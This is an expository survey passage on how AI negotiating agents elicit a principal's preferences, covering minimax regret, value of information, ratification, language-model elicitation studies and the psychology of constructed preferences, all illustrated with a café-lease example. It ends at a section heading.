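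If the maximum regret is still too high, the agent should ask a question that reduces it. *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, by Wang and Boutilier, compares several ways to do this with as few questions as possible. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, by Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), describes a later strategy. In it, the agent takes the option it would choose now and the rival that could cause the most regret, and asks about the unknown number that contributes most to the possible gap between them.

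Suppose the agent has only the original two leases to choose from and is about to choose the lopsided one. The regret from that choice is 0.2c − 0.05, and c has a range of 0.5. Halving that range could reduce the regret by 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, which would eliminate it. A number that affects both leases equally would cancel out, so the agent would not ask about it.

*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* extends this strategy to GAI models, in which utility is a sum of terms over small groups of issues. It uses four kinds of question. In the two local kinds, the principal considers a single group of issues and compares two combinations, or one combination with a gamble. The two global kinds are harder because she has to compare complete outcomes with each other or with gambles.

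The researchers tested the strategy on choosing a rental car with 26 attributes, about 62 billion possible configurations and 378 unknown numbers. In fewer than 40 questions, most versions, even those that asked only local questions, reduced the minimax regret from 0.30 to 0.05. Versions limited to local comparisons did less well overall, although they were very effective for about the first ten questions. Only versions that asked global questions reduced the regret to zero. The researchers simulated the principals with 20 randomly generated utility functions, and the program knew from the start which attributes interacted.

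### Weighing the likely gain

Minimax regret does not depend on how likely each possibility is. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that c is 0 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.5. Both original leases still have a maximum regret of 0.05, but the lopsided one is clearly the better choice.

The Bayesian approach gives the agent a probability distribution over the principal's possible utility functions. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, start from such a distribution and refine it with her answers. They stop asking when the expected loss from the agent's current recommendation falls below a chosen threshold. To compare questions, an agent can calculate each one's *expected value of information*:

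EVOI(q) = Σ P(r) · max over x of E[u(x) | r] − max over x of E[u(x)].

Here r runs over the possible replies to question q. The first term is the expected utility if the agent picks the best option after hearing the reply, and the second is the expected utility if it picks now.

Suppose every value of c between 0 and 0.5 is equally likely, and the agent can ask the owner which of the two original leases she prefers. Without asking, it expects a utility of 0.4375 from either. If she picks the lopsided lease, c is below 0.25, and that lease is worth 0.49375 on average. If she picks the balanced lease, c is above 0.25, and that lease is worth 0.40625 on average. The two replies are equally likely, so the expected utility after asking is 0.45, and the question is worth

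0.45 − 0.4375 = 0.0125.

The agent should ask the question if the expected gain of 0.0125 outweighs the trouble of answering. At the earlier rate of £8 a month in rent for each 0.01 of utility, that gain is worth £10 a month, or £600 over a five-year lease, so she would probably spare a minute to answer. With the 90–10 beliefs, the question is worth only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, because her answer would probably not change the agent's choice.

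The exact terms of a question also affect its value. The agent could ask her to choose between the largest shop with the worst hours and a draw that gives a 37.5 per cent chance of the best lease and otherwise the worst. She will take the shop if c is below 0.25, so her answer is as useful as a direct comparison of the two leases. If the chance in the draw is 30 per cent instead, she will take the shop whenever c is below 0.4. That question is worth only 0.008, because if she takes the shop, the agent will choose the lopsided lease even though the balanced one might still be better.

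Braziunas applied the expected value of information to the rental-car problem, using yes-or-no questions about small groups of attributes. Simulated principals answered truthfully, and 50 questions cut the error, measured as the shortfall from the best possible utility, by at least half. Questions about randomly chosen combinations cut it by at most 20 per cent after 100. The program's starting assumptions also made a large difference. Before any questions, the error was about 13 per cent when the program treated all values as equally likely, and just over 2 per cent when its assumptions were more informative. Those assumptions were accurate by design, because Braziunas drew the simulated principals from the same distributions, whereas a real agent might assign high confidence to wrong assumptions about café owners.

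Both this program and the calculation above are *myopic*, which means they value each question as if it were the last. The value the program gave the best question fell to zero after 20 to 30 questions on average, and the program then picked questions at random. Further questions may still be useful at that point. Suppose one lease leads another by 0.03 on average, and two unknown facts could each raise or lower the lead by 0.02 with equal probability. Neither fact alone can reverse the order, so asking about only one has no value. If both lower the lead, which has a one-in-four chance, the second lease is better by 0.01. Asking both questions is therefore worth 0.0025. Planning sequences of questions would solve this problem, but the calculation quickly becomes too large.

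### What the other side will accept

The examples so far assume that the agent can have whichever lease it chooses. In a negotiation, the landlord may refuse, so the value of a question also depends on what he will accept. *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag and Kaisers, 2017) accounts for this. Its agent estimates the probability that the other side would accept each possible offer, plans a sequence of offers, and calculates the sequence's expected utility. It then calculates how much each possible answer from the principal would improve the plan.

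In the paper's example, an agent sells electricity to a neighbour for a householder called Alice. It can offer two deals. Suppose the safe one is worth 0.7 to her, and the other is equally likely to be worth anything from 0.5 to 1. The uncertain deal is worth 0.75 on average, so the agent plans to offer it first. It could ask Alice whether that deal is worth more than 0.75. If she said yes, the agent would keep its plan, but if she said no, the deal's average worth would fall to 0.625 and the agent would offer the safe deal first.

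The order makes a difference only if the neighbour would accept both deals, because otherwise Alice gets the same result either way. If α and β are the two acceptance probabilities, the question is worth

½ × (0.7 − 0.625) × αβ = 0.0375αβ.

That is about 0.009 if each probability is one half. If the safe deal were worth only 0.6, the question would be worth nothing, because even a "no" would leave the agent's plan unchanged. The same factor applies to the café. If the landlord is 50 per cent likely to accept each of the two leases, asking the owner which she prefers is worth a quarter as much as before, or £2.50 a month.

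Under Baarslag and Kaisers' *stopping rule*, the agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, updates its beliefs and repeats. When no question is worth the burden, the agent starts making offers, though it can repeat the calculation later if the talks bring new information. Baarslag and Kaisers prove that if acceptance probabilities are independent, the agent can find the best sequence of offers by adding one at a time instead of checking every possible sequence, which would be impossible with more than a few offers.

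The method assumes no particular form of utility function, additive or otherwise. In the simulations, the agent kept a separate estimate for every offer and asked questions such as "Is this offer worth more than 0.6?", which a simulated user always answered truthfully. The agent did better than one that chose questions only to reduce its uncertainty. When the penalty for asking a question was less than 6 per cent of the highest possible utility, it also did significantly better than an agent that asked nothing.

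An agent that estimates the value of each offer separately can capture any interaction between issues, but it needs to ask more questions as the number of offers grows. It cannot use what the café owner thinks of 100 square metres and 65 hours to estimate what she thinks of 100 square metres and 64 hours. *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models* (Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag, 2019) uses a *Gaussian process*, a probability model that can link the estimates for similar outcomes. When the principal compares two outcomes, the agent also adjusts its estimates for others like them. The model does not assume additivity, and the principal only has to say which outcome she prefers or that she has no preference.

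In this model, each question multiplies the final reward by a factor just below 1. If the factor is 0.97, the agent asks only if it expects the answer to raise its reward by more than about 3.1 per cent. Otherwise it accepts the current offer or makes its own.

Leahu and colleagues tested the method with a simulated user and a single issue with ten possible outcomes, scored from 1 to 10. With no penalty for asking questions, the agent asked about ten and scored 7.66, while an agent that chose questions at random asked about four and scored 4.80. When each question reduced the reward by 1.5 per cent, both agents asked about four and a half on average, and the agent using the method scored 6.98 against 4.28 for the random one. So most of the gain came from choosing better questions rather than asking more of them. Leahu and colleagues expect the method to extend to several issues that depend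 on one another, but did not test this.

Their utility scores are essentially ranks, so they are of little use in deciding whether to hold out for a better offer. If only the four extreme café leases were ranked, the agent would also give the two café owners identical scores.

### Asking before the talks

Before the talks start, an agent doesn't know which offers it will have to compare. Magra, Baarslag and Spreij (2024), in *Querying user preferences in automated negotiation*, therefore choose questions that narrow down the possible utility functions as much as possible. They measure a question's *information potential* by its least informative answer:

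I(q) = min over r of [−log₂ P(r)],

where P(r) is the share of the remaining possibilities that fit reply r. A yes-or-no question scores at most 1, when each answer rules out half of them. With all values of c between 0 and 0.5 equally likely, the question about a 37.5 per cent draw scores 1. The question about a 30 per cent draw scores only 0.32, because a "yes" leaves 80 per cent of the possibilities.

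Narrowing the possibilities is useful preparation, but it doesn't always improve a decision. If the lopsided lease allowed 57 hours a week instead of 49, it would be better than the balanced one for every possible c. The 37.5 per cent question would still score 1, but the answer wouldn't help an agent choose between those two leases.

The general framework allows any utility function that can be described by a fixed list of numbers, including the café formula with its unknown c. Magra and colleagues apply it to additive functions with unknown weights. Their agent needs to know only the best and worst level of each issue. It first asks whether the principal would rather have the best level on issue 1 or on issue 2, with everything else at its worst. It then adds the best level of the next issue to the option the principal rejected and asks again. With five issues, four such questions rule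 out all but a sixteenth of the possible weights.

No other method is guaranteed to eliminate more, although a lucky sequence of questions might. In simulations, random questions did no better about 74 to 90 per cent of the time. Magra and colleagues did not test the method with people or establish how much it would improve the deals an agent makes.

This procedure can go wrong without any warning when preferences are not additive. Take the tenant whose area and hours are complements and whose terrace and window are substitutes. With the issues in the order area, terrace, hours and window, her answers would be these:

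| First option | Second option | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Area (0.2) | Terrace (0.3) | Terrace |
| Area and hours (0.6) | Terrace (0.3) | Area and hours |
| Area and hours (0.6) | Terrace and window (0.4) | Area and hours |

The numbers in brackets are her utilities, which the agent can't see. An agent that assumes additivity must conclude from the first and third answers that longer hours matter more to her than a window. But when everything else is at its worst, she prefers the window to the longer hours, by 0.3 to 0.2. All three answers are truthful and fit additive weights, so the agent has no reason to suspect that her preferences aren't additive.

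The agent therefore needs to ask about interactions before it asks about weights. Testing every pair of issues separately takes too long, but the 50-50 question for additive independence also works with groups of issues. For example, the agent can split six issues into two groups of three and ask the principal to choose between two gambles. The first gives an even chance of both groups being at their best or both at their worst. The second always puts one group at its best and the other at its worst, with an even chance of which is which. If the issues interact only in pairs, a preference for either gamble means that at least one of the nine pairs that cross the groups interacts. The agent can then split the groups again to find it.

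Indifference is less informative, because interactions can cancel out. If the agent puts the tenant's area and terrace in one group and her hours and window in the other, each gamble is worth 0.5 to her and the agent detects neither interaction. Testing area alone against the other three issues would reveal its interaction with hours. The groups also have to be small. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* cites earlier research suggesting people have difficulty considering more than five or six attributes at once. Braziunas gives primary importance to methods for finding out which issues interact.

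Before the talks, an agent should ask which issues interact, because the answer affects how it should interpret almost everything else. It can leave close comparisons until the talks.

### Taking the deal back to the principal

An agent can also negotiate a provisional deal and ask the principal to *ratify* it (approve it before it becomes binding). This protects her from a bad deal, and the agent learns about her preferences from her decision. *Automated privacy negotiations with preference uncertainty* (Filipczuk, Baarslag and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 132 students. An app offered them points, convertible into money, for access to five kinds of data on their own phones, such as contacts, messages and photos. For half of the students, an agent negotiated a provisional deal, and the student could accept it or change the permissions and request a new quote.

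The agent assumed that each student's valuation was additive. When a student rejected one deal in favour of another, it inferred that the second was worth at least as much to them as the first and adjusted its weights. The students' choices often contradicted one another, so the agent looked for the weights that came closest to fitting them all. Some apparent contradictions may be interactions between issues. Someone might gladly share either contacts or messages for 20 points but refuse to share both for 40, because together they reveal who said what. No additive valuation fits those three choices, so the agent would treat at least one of them as an error.

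Over eight rounds, the researchers measured how many of the proposed permissions each student left unchanged. Students left 65 per cent unchanged when the agent used data from people with similar attitudes to privacy, and 59 per cent when it learned from each student individually. Students who negotiated without an agent left 61 per cent of randomly chosen starting settings unchanged. Individual learning therefore did slightly worse than random settings on average, but it improved with practice and was the most accurate method in the seventh round. Students also shared data more than 2.5 times as often as those who could only accept or refuse an offer. That increase came from being able to negotiate, with or without an agent, so it isn't evidence that the agents had learned the students' preferences.

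Ratification works best against deals that are plainly bad for the principal. The café owner would refuse a terrace with a five o'clock closing time even if nobody had asked her about that combination.

She is much less likely to notice that she could have had something better. Suppose her agent uses equal weights and brings back the lopsided lease. It is worth 0.325 to her, and staying where she is would be worth 0.3, so she approves. The balanced lease would have been worth 0.375, but the agent scored it lower and never proposed it. She loses the equivalent of £40 a month and can't know it. Ratification also can't recover good offers that the agent has already turned down.

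People aren't always content with a deal they approved, either. After each round, the app showed students samples of the data they had shared and asked how they felt about it. They regretted about 16 per cent of the permissions they had granted, with no significant difference between students with and without an agent. The random starting settings may also have influenced students slightly. In the first round, these settings matched 53 to 56 per cent of students' choices, while the researchers expected them to match half. Students who wanted to change a deal also lost ten points for each new quote.

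The other side may withdraw while the agent consults its principal. Suppose the agent has a lease ready to sign. It thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the lease is worse for the principal than staying put, by 0.1, and a 90 per cent chance that it is better, by 0.2. Asking her first would avoid an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the landlord lets the premises to someone else while she decides, the expected loss from waiting is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.009, so asking is slightly better, before counting her time. If that chance is 10 per cent, the expected loss from waiting rises to 0.018, and the agent should sign without asking.

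It is harder to measure how much an agent's questions bother the person it represents. Baarslag and Kaisers leave this to future work, although their rule for when the agent should stop asking depends on it. In Filipczuk and colleagues' study, students rated the effort on a 20-point scale. The average was 3.6 with the agent that used privacy types, 5.3 without an agent and 5.9 with the agent that learned individually. A poor agent can therefore create more work than it saves. The researchers also warn of *consent fatigue*, in which people who receive too many requests start accepting them without reading. If a café chain's manager has to approve forty leases in an afternoon, she may approve the last ones unread, which would do little to protect the chain.

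An agent can make ratification more useful by bringing back two deals that it scores almost equally, if the other side will keep both open. The café owner could then choose between the lopsided lease and the balanced one, and the agent would learn from her choice whether c is above or below 0.25.

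## Can a language model elicit preferences in conversation?

A café owner who tells her agent that "the terrace is useless unless we open in the evening" has described an interaction between two issues in one sentence. An agent that relied on numerical queries might have to ask her to compare many gambles to find the same interaction. A language model can read her sentence, so an agent built on one could let her explain what she wants in her own words and then ask her about anything unclear.

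The sentence still leaves out the numbers. If the café has to close early, a terrace would lower the lease's value to her from 0.4 to 0.2, but "useless", taken literally, means that it leaves that value unchanged. If her reservation value is 0.3, an agent that takes her literally will accept a lease she would want it to refuse. The sentence also doesn't show how much extra rent the terrace is worth to her if the café can stay open. The agent therefore needs at least two more answers, but it now has enough information to choose its questions. It could first ask, "If you had to close at five, would the landlord have to lower the rent before you'd take the terrace?"

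### A formula or a transcript

The agent can turn the conversation into an explicit utility function, such as a GAI model with a joint term for the terrace and evening opening, and score offers with it. Alternatively, it can keep the text and have the language model reread it for each offer. The agents in Anthropic's Project Deal worked from text.

Text can include details that a formula leaves out. If the landlord offers evening opening on Fridays and Saturdays only, a formula that treats evening opening as yes or no can't score the offer, but a language model might assess it from the owner's remark that her customers come after work. It is harder to decide from text alone whether to accept an offer or wait for a 40 per cent chance of a better one, because that takes numbers. A model that judges each offer separately may also give answers that don't fit any single utility function. An explicit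 function at least lets the owner check the preferences the agent is acting on.

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) builds an explicit model of a person's preferences from conversation and uses a Bayesian method to choose the questions. In simulated portfolio choices, its recommendations had lower regret after a few questions than those of systems that used only a language model.

Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, also turn text into numbers, but they put the numerical questions to the model instead of the person. They asked 781 workers on Prolific, a website for paid research studies, to describe the tasks they liked and disliked. For each of 50 tasks, a language model read a worker's description and answered the kind of probability question that Keeney asked Nair, comparing the task for certain with a gamble between the worker's favourite task and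 the least suitable one. Because the model scores whole tasks, its numbers can reflect an interaction between, say, pay and length without anyone specifying a term for it. Rusak and colleagues cite *Eliciting human preferences with language models* (Li, Tamkin, Goodman and Andreas, 2023) as early evidence that models can turn descriptions of tastes into precise preferences.

### Bidding for bundles

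Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, tested language models in auctions where the bidders care about combinations of items. Each bidder has a *proxy*, an agent that asks her questions and bids for her. The proxy records what it learns as an *XOR bid*, a list of bundles with a value for each. A bundle is worth as much as the most valuable listed bundle it contains:

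v(b) = max of v(b′) over all listed bundles b′ contained in b.

XOR stands for "exclusive or", because the bidder gets the value of one listed bundle, not the sum of several. The earlier buyer values one item at 7, another at 5, and the two together at 7. Her XOR bid needs entries only for the single items, because the pair automatically gets the higher of their two values. Complements need an entry for the combination, so a camper might list a tent at $20 and a tent with a sleeping bag at $60.

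XOR bids can represent any preferences with *free disposal*, which means that adding an item never makes a bundle worth less. They can't represent a reversal like the café owner's over the terrace. They are also awkward for additive preferences. If each of six items has some value, every bundle is worth more than any smaller bundle inside it, so all 63 non-empty bundles need an entry.

In each round, the auctioneer calculates prices and an allocation from the proxies' bids. If a bidder would prefer a different bundle at those prices, her proxy finds out more and updates its bid.

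The classical proxy, which Huang and colleagues adapted from a 2004 method by Lahaie and Parkes, starts with an empty list. It shows the bidder a bundle and a set of prices, and she says whether she would rather have something else. If she names another bundle, she gives its value, and then its value with one item removed. If the value hasn't changed, the proxy leaves that item out for good. It then repeats the test with the next item. Suppose the buyer above names the pair, worth 7. Removing item 1 lowers the value to 5, so item 1 stays. Removing item 2 leaves the value at 7, so the proxy drops item 2 and lists item 1 at 7. If a bidder's preferences take *m* entries to describe and there are *n* items, the proxy will learn them exactly with at most *m* questions about prices and *mn* about values.

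Huang and colleagues compared this proxy with three that use a language model. They measured *efficiency*, which is the total value the bidders place on what they receive, divided by the highest possible total.

| Proxy | Interactions with each bidder to reach 75% efficiency |
|---|---|
| Classical procedure | 10 |
| Language model chooses the queries | about 10 |
| It also infers values for bundles it hasn't asked about | 4 |
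| It also begins with one open question | 2 |

The paper's claim of "up to five times fewer queries" comes from comparing the 2 queries in the last row with the 10 in the first. It applies at 75 per cent efficiency, when a quarter of the possible value is still missing. Having a language model choose the queries made little difference. The savings came from inferring values and from the open question, although the answer to that question counts as one interaction however long it takes.

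The proxies multiply every inferred value by 0.75 before they report it. Prices in this auction come from the bids, so a proxy that bid too high could make its bidder pay more for a bundle than it was worth to her. But the discount can hide a complement. Suppose a bidder says a tent is worth $40 to her, and the model correctly infers that a tent with a sleeping bag is worth $50. The discount lowers the inferred value to $37.50, which is less than the value of the tent alone. The proxy therefore values the pair at $40, as if the sleeping bag added nothing, until it asks her about the pair.

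A hybrid proxy uses the language model for the first ten rounds, then switches to the classical procedure and gradually phases out the inferred values. The hybrid reached a good approximation of the bidders' values much sooner than the classical proxy, but the classical proxy needed about ten fewer rounds to learn the values exactly. Huang and colleagues conclude that open questions are more useful for approximating preferences than for learning them exactly.

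### Choosing a schedule of courses

People don't necessarily report interactions when a form lets them. Course Match, which business schools including Wharton use to assign courses, lets students score each course and add a bonus or penalty for pairs of courses. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites a laboratory experiment by Budish and Kessler in which students made limited use of these features and sometimes seemed to make outright mistakes.

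Soumalias and colleagues propose that each student also write a paragraph about what she wants. She might say that two courses complement each other, or that two others overlap and she needs only one. A language model reads the paragraph and chooses between two schedules on her behalf, about 300 times. Her answers on the form and the model's choices train a neural network that scores every possible schedule. The network is an explicit value function, but the interactions between courses would be hard to read from it.

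When the model only gave its choice, it picked the right schedule 59.6 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Soumalias and colleagues then made it work through a template, in which it recalled the courses in each schedule, noted which of the student's preferences they met, listed the complements and then the substitutes, and gave its reasoning before choosing. Accuracy rose to 72.3 per cent. With the template, students received schedules worth 19.3 per cent more to them than schedules based on the form alone. Without it, the gain was 3.3 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance.

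In the same simulation, an existing method that asks the students themselves to make 20 comparisons raised the value by 14.2 per cent. Many mediocre answers from a model therefore helped somewhat more than a few good ones from the student. This advantage depends heavily on how accurate the model's answers are. When Soumalias and colleagues replaced the model with artificial answers of known accuracy, the gain was 26.5 per cent at 70 per cent accuracy and 4.3 per cent at 60 per cent. At 55 per cent accuracy, students ended up 14 per cent worse off than with the form alone.

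Those artificial errors were independent, so many cancelled out. A model that overlooked the same complement in every comparison would err in the same direction each time, and asking it more questions would only reinforce the error. Soumalias and colleagues also report that their models were weaker when a comparison depended on numerical trade-offs. Negotiations involve many such trade-offs, such as whether another £400 a month justifies longer hours. The courses in the simulation had unlimited places, so the results show how well the system learned preferences, not how students would fare when competing for seats.

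### When a model plays the principal

In both studies, language models also simulated the people. Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write a description of each of their 27 bidders, who bid in groups of three for six items such as headphones and tablets. The model revised each description for clarity and added dollar values for particular bundles, then added a procedure for valuing the remaining bundles that accounted for substitutes and complements. Few real bidders would have worked out so thoroughly how the items affect one another's value. The proxies ran on the same model, which may have made the descriptions easier for them to interpret. The simulation enforced free disposal, so adding an item never lowered a bundle's value and no bidder's preferences reversed.

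Huang and colleagues checked their bidders by giving the same descriptions to a Google model, which assigned similar values to the bundles. The two models interpreted the descriptions similarly, but a person might still answer differently from both. Huang and colleagues leave tests with human bidders to future work.

Soumalias and colleagues gave a language model each simulated student's numerical utilities, including the complements and substitutes, and told it to describe them in the first person without exact numbers. The method still worked when they shortened these descriptions. But the experiment mainly tests whether a model can apply interactions that somebody has already put into words, and a real student might not think to mention them.

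Simulated respondents remain common because they are cheap and researchers know their true preferences. In *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), for instance, a language model plays a decision-maker who has a hidden utility function and must express it as a person would, by voicing worries about after-school programmes instead of quoting numbers. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) uses models in place of customers in *conjoint analysis*, a market-research method that infers the value of a product's features from choices between versions of it. But it warns that models do not respond as people do, so questionnaires designed for people need adjusting. In *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025), a model matched the choices of some customers it was imitating substantially more often than those of others.

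### What happens with real people

Some of Rusak and colleagues' workers mentioned interactions between issues unprompted. One found tasks easier on a phone but was open to using a computer if a survey seemed fun or interesting, so the importance of the device depended on the content. Another wanted to avoid anything longer than about 20 minutes, even if the pay looked good. In a weighted sum, high enough pay would outweigh the extra time and break that rule.

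It is harder to say how well the model understood the workers, because when they ranked the 50 tasks themselves, most left much of the list in its original random order. The rankings they submitted could be reached in an average of 19 moves, compared with about 39 for a thorough sort. The model's rankings were closer to the workers' than random ones were, and they matched better for workers who had put more effort into sorting.

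Because these rankings were a poor benchmark, Rusak and colleagues invited the workers back two days later, and 704 returned. Each chose from up to three tasks: one from an allocation based on the model's utilities, one from an allocation based on the workers' own rankings, and one from a game in which each worker applied for a single task and might get nothing. Workers tended to choose a task from one of the two allocations when many of them wanted the same tasks, and the task from the game when they wanted different ones. The model's utilities were therefore good enough to produce matches that people wanted, but the experiment doesn't show that they were better than the workers' incomplete rankings. The allocations also followed different rules, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the utilities.

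Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written instructions with choices more directly. Their 267 participants chose between 13 pairs of money lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent, and then chose between 13 new pairs. An agent that knew nothing about a participant predicted 65 per cent of the new choices. An agent given the written instructions predicted 71 per cent, and one given the 13 earlier choices predicted 74 per cent. Two earlier choices from the more revealing questions were as useful as the instructions.

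Words can express such preferences. When the language model Claude wrote a description based on a participant's choices, an agent using that description predicted 73 per cent of the new choices. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, while participants' own averaged 239. Instructions worked better than choices for 28 per cent of participants, but people were poor at telling which would work better for them. Among those for whom one agent did better, 56 per cent picked that agent, not significantly more than chance.

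An agent could use both sources, but it must then decide what to do when they conflict. In such cases, Claude followed the written instructions 67 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 49 per cent. Two agents running on different models could therefore act on different preferences even with the same information about the café owner.

Ellis and Huang's participants wrote a single set of instructions and nobody asked them follow-up questions, so a conversation might have done better. The lotteries also involved only money. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to a negotiation over several issues in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They asked 26 people to compare the results of heart-transplant policies on six measures, including years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and the distance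 hearts had to travel. An algorithm fitted a weighted sum to each person's answers over about 40 comparisons. Each person then answered ten more questions as a test.

Thirteen of the participants had also explained some of their choices in writing. If their explanations described interactions, a language model could in principle have used them to beat the weighted sum, but none of the three models did. The weighted sums predicted 82.3 per cent of these participants' test answers, while models given their earlier answers and explanations predicted between 64.6 and 73.1 per cent. Giving the models the weighted sum as well raised the best result to 79.2 per cent. That is four of the 130 answers short of the weighted sum, so the two may be equally good. The participants may have had few interactions to report or left them out, or the models may have failed to use them. The study does not show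 which of these happened, and participants were not asked directly how the measures affected one another.

### Interactions nobody mentions

A harder test would be to have a model detect an interaction that the principal hasn't stated. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) finds that models can uncover unstated preferences through conversation, though their success varies considerably between tasks. But GPT-4o played the users, and the benchmark doesn't test for interactions between issues.

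A language model might reasonably guess that a café needs both space and long hours. That is true for the first café owner, but for the second the two are substitutes. If the second owner hasn't mentioned her loan, the model may have no way to tell her apart from the first. A fair test would need people whose preferences interact in atypical ways. Researchers could measure those interactions separately, for example with the 50-50 question, and compare them with what the model inferred from a conversation that didn't mention them.

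An agent can also vary how it asks. *When and How to Ask* (2026) had people judge replies from a recommendation system at different stages of a conversation. Some replies asked about attributes and others about particular items, and neither kind worked best at every stage. An agent might ask the café owner about attributes with "Is there anything you'd want only if you also got something else?", or it might describe a whole lease with a terrace and a five o'clock closing time and ask what she thinks of it. The specific lease could bring the interaction to mind even if the general question hadn't.

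The agent can then tell her what it has concluded. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested this in two experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 choosing films. After each choice, participants read a plain-language description of what a preference model had inferred, and they could correct it. For example, a participant told that she loved emotionally rich films could change "love" to "indifferent". These corrections improved the model's predictions of later choices, and participants preferred the resulting profiles.

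Their model is a weighted sum, so each statement concerns one quality and participants could not add a condition. An agent with a joint term for the terrace and evening opening could offer the café owner a conditional statement to correct, such as "If you have to close at five, I'll count a terrace as making no difference." She could reply that a terrace would then be worse than no terrace.

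## How reliable are a person's answers?

When the café owner corrects her agent about the terrace, the agent assumes the correction is what she wants. That is reasonable if she already had a settled view. But she may never have thought about a terrace that closes at five o'clock until the agent mentioned it. In that case, the question helped shape her answer, and different wording might have led to a different one.

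### Is there a utility function to find?

The psychologist Paul Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often build a preference when someone asks for it, instead of looking up one they already have. Some of the best-known evidence comes from an experiment he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971. They offered students pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Students tended to choose the safer bet but asked a higher price for the riskier one when they imagined selling it. Of 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they chose the safer bet. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*. It differs from the café owner's reversal over the terrace because her preference is consistent and depends on the hours, while the students ranked the same two bets in opposite orders.

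The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the students had no reason to think hard, so in 1979 they repeated the experiment with real money. The reversals persisted. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) traded with their participants, so that anyone who priced bets inconsistently lost money on each round of trades. After a few rounds, most of the reversals disappeared. People apparently regard at least some of these inconsistencies as mistakes once they lose money on them.

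Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, accept that people construct many of their preferences, especially when a choice is complex or unfamiliar, and propose a "building code" for constructing them well. Decision analysts can similarly reply that the purpose of the interview is to construct preferences carefully. When Nair lowered the planning committee's ideal for staff training during Keeney's interview, his figure was a better guide to what the company should want, although it reflected what the committee had said less accurately.

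This reply is convincing only if careful interviews lead to similar results. Suppose one thorough interview would give the café owner constants of 0.25, another would give her constants of 0.30, and she would defend either result. Then there is no fact about which is right, and the agent should treat the gap as uncertainty that more questions won't remove. The gap is probably smaller for rent and opening hours, which she deals with every week, than for a terrace she has never had.

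The owner's preferences may also change once the talks begin. Gimpel argues in *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining* that people may judge each issue against a reference point that changes with the offers. Suppose the landlord offers 75 hours a week and then goes back to 65. The owner might have been pleased with 65 hours at the start, but now that feels like a loss. The utility function doesn't determine whether her agent should follow the preferences she stated beforehand or the ones she has now, so the agent has to decide.

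### Two ways of asking

Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1982), in *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions*, examine features of an interview that should make no difference but do. These include the probabilities the analyst picks, whether the person imagines taking on a risk or getting rid of one, and whether the analyst asks for a certainty equivalent or a probability. In the Keeney–Raiffa interview, the agent uses certainty equivalents for the single-issue curves and probabilities for the scaling constants, so a difference between the two methods affects the utilities the formula gives.

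Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) tested whether people give consistent answers when a preference is elicited in two ways. People first named the sure amount they found as good as a 50-50 gamble. A week later, the researchers offered them that amount and asked what chance of winning would make the gamble just as good. A consistent person would say 50 per cent, but when the gamble involved gains, people tended to name a higher chance.

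One explanation is that a sure option in the question becomes a reference point, so that the person sees the gamble as a chance to gain or lose from there. Suppose losses count double for the café owner. Her agent asks what chance of the best lease, rather than the worst, would be as good as the largest area with the worst hours. That lease is worth 0.25 to her, so she sees a possible gain of 0.75 and a possible loss of 0.25. She is indifferent when

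0.75*p* = 2 × 0.25(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 0.4. If she answers the same way about hours, the agent will record two constants of 0.4 where the correct figures are 0.25. The coefficient of *ah*, which is 1 − k₁ − k₂, comes out at 0.2 instead of 0.5. Most of the interaction has vanished because of how the agent put the question.

Even when questions don't involve gambles, people's answers can depend on whether they choose between options or fill in a value that makes the options equally attractive. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, asked people in Israel about two road-safety programmes. One would hold deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and the other to 570 for $12 million. When people chose between the programmes, 67 per cent took the one that saved more lives. Others were given the same problem with one figure missing and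 filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. With two candidates for an engineering job, one better technically and the other better with people, 65 per cent chose the technical one, but only 34 per cent of the filled-in answers favoured him.

People seem to give the more important issue more weight when they choose between options than when they fill in a number. An agent is likely to ask both kinds of question. It might set the constants by asking the owner how many extra hours would make up for a smaller shop, then check them by asking her to pick between two leases. If her answers conflict, she may not have made a mistake in either.

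The weights people give also respond too little to the ranges of the issues. Scaling constants should change whenever a concession narrows an issue's range. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, changed the ranges in their questions and found that people adjusted their weights much less than they should have. Fischer (1995) found that questions about trade-offs were more sensitive to ranges than ratings of importance were. So after a concession, the agent should recalculate the constants rather than ask for new ones, provided that the old ones came from questions that made the person think about the ranges.

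### How a distorted probability becomes an interaction

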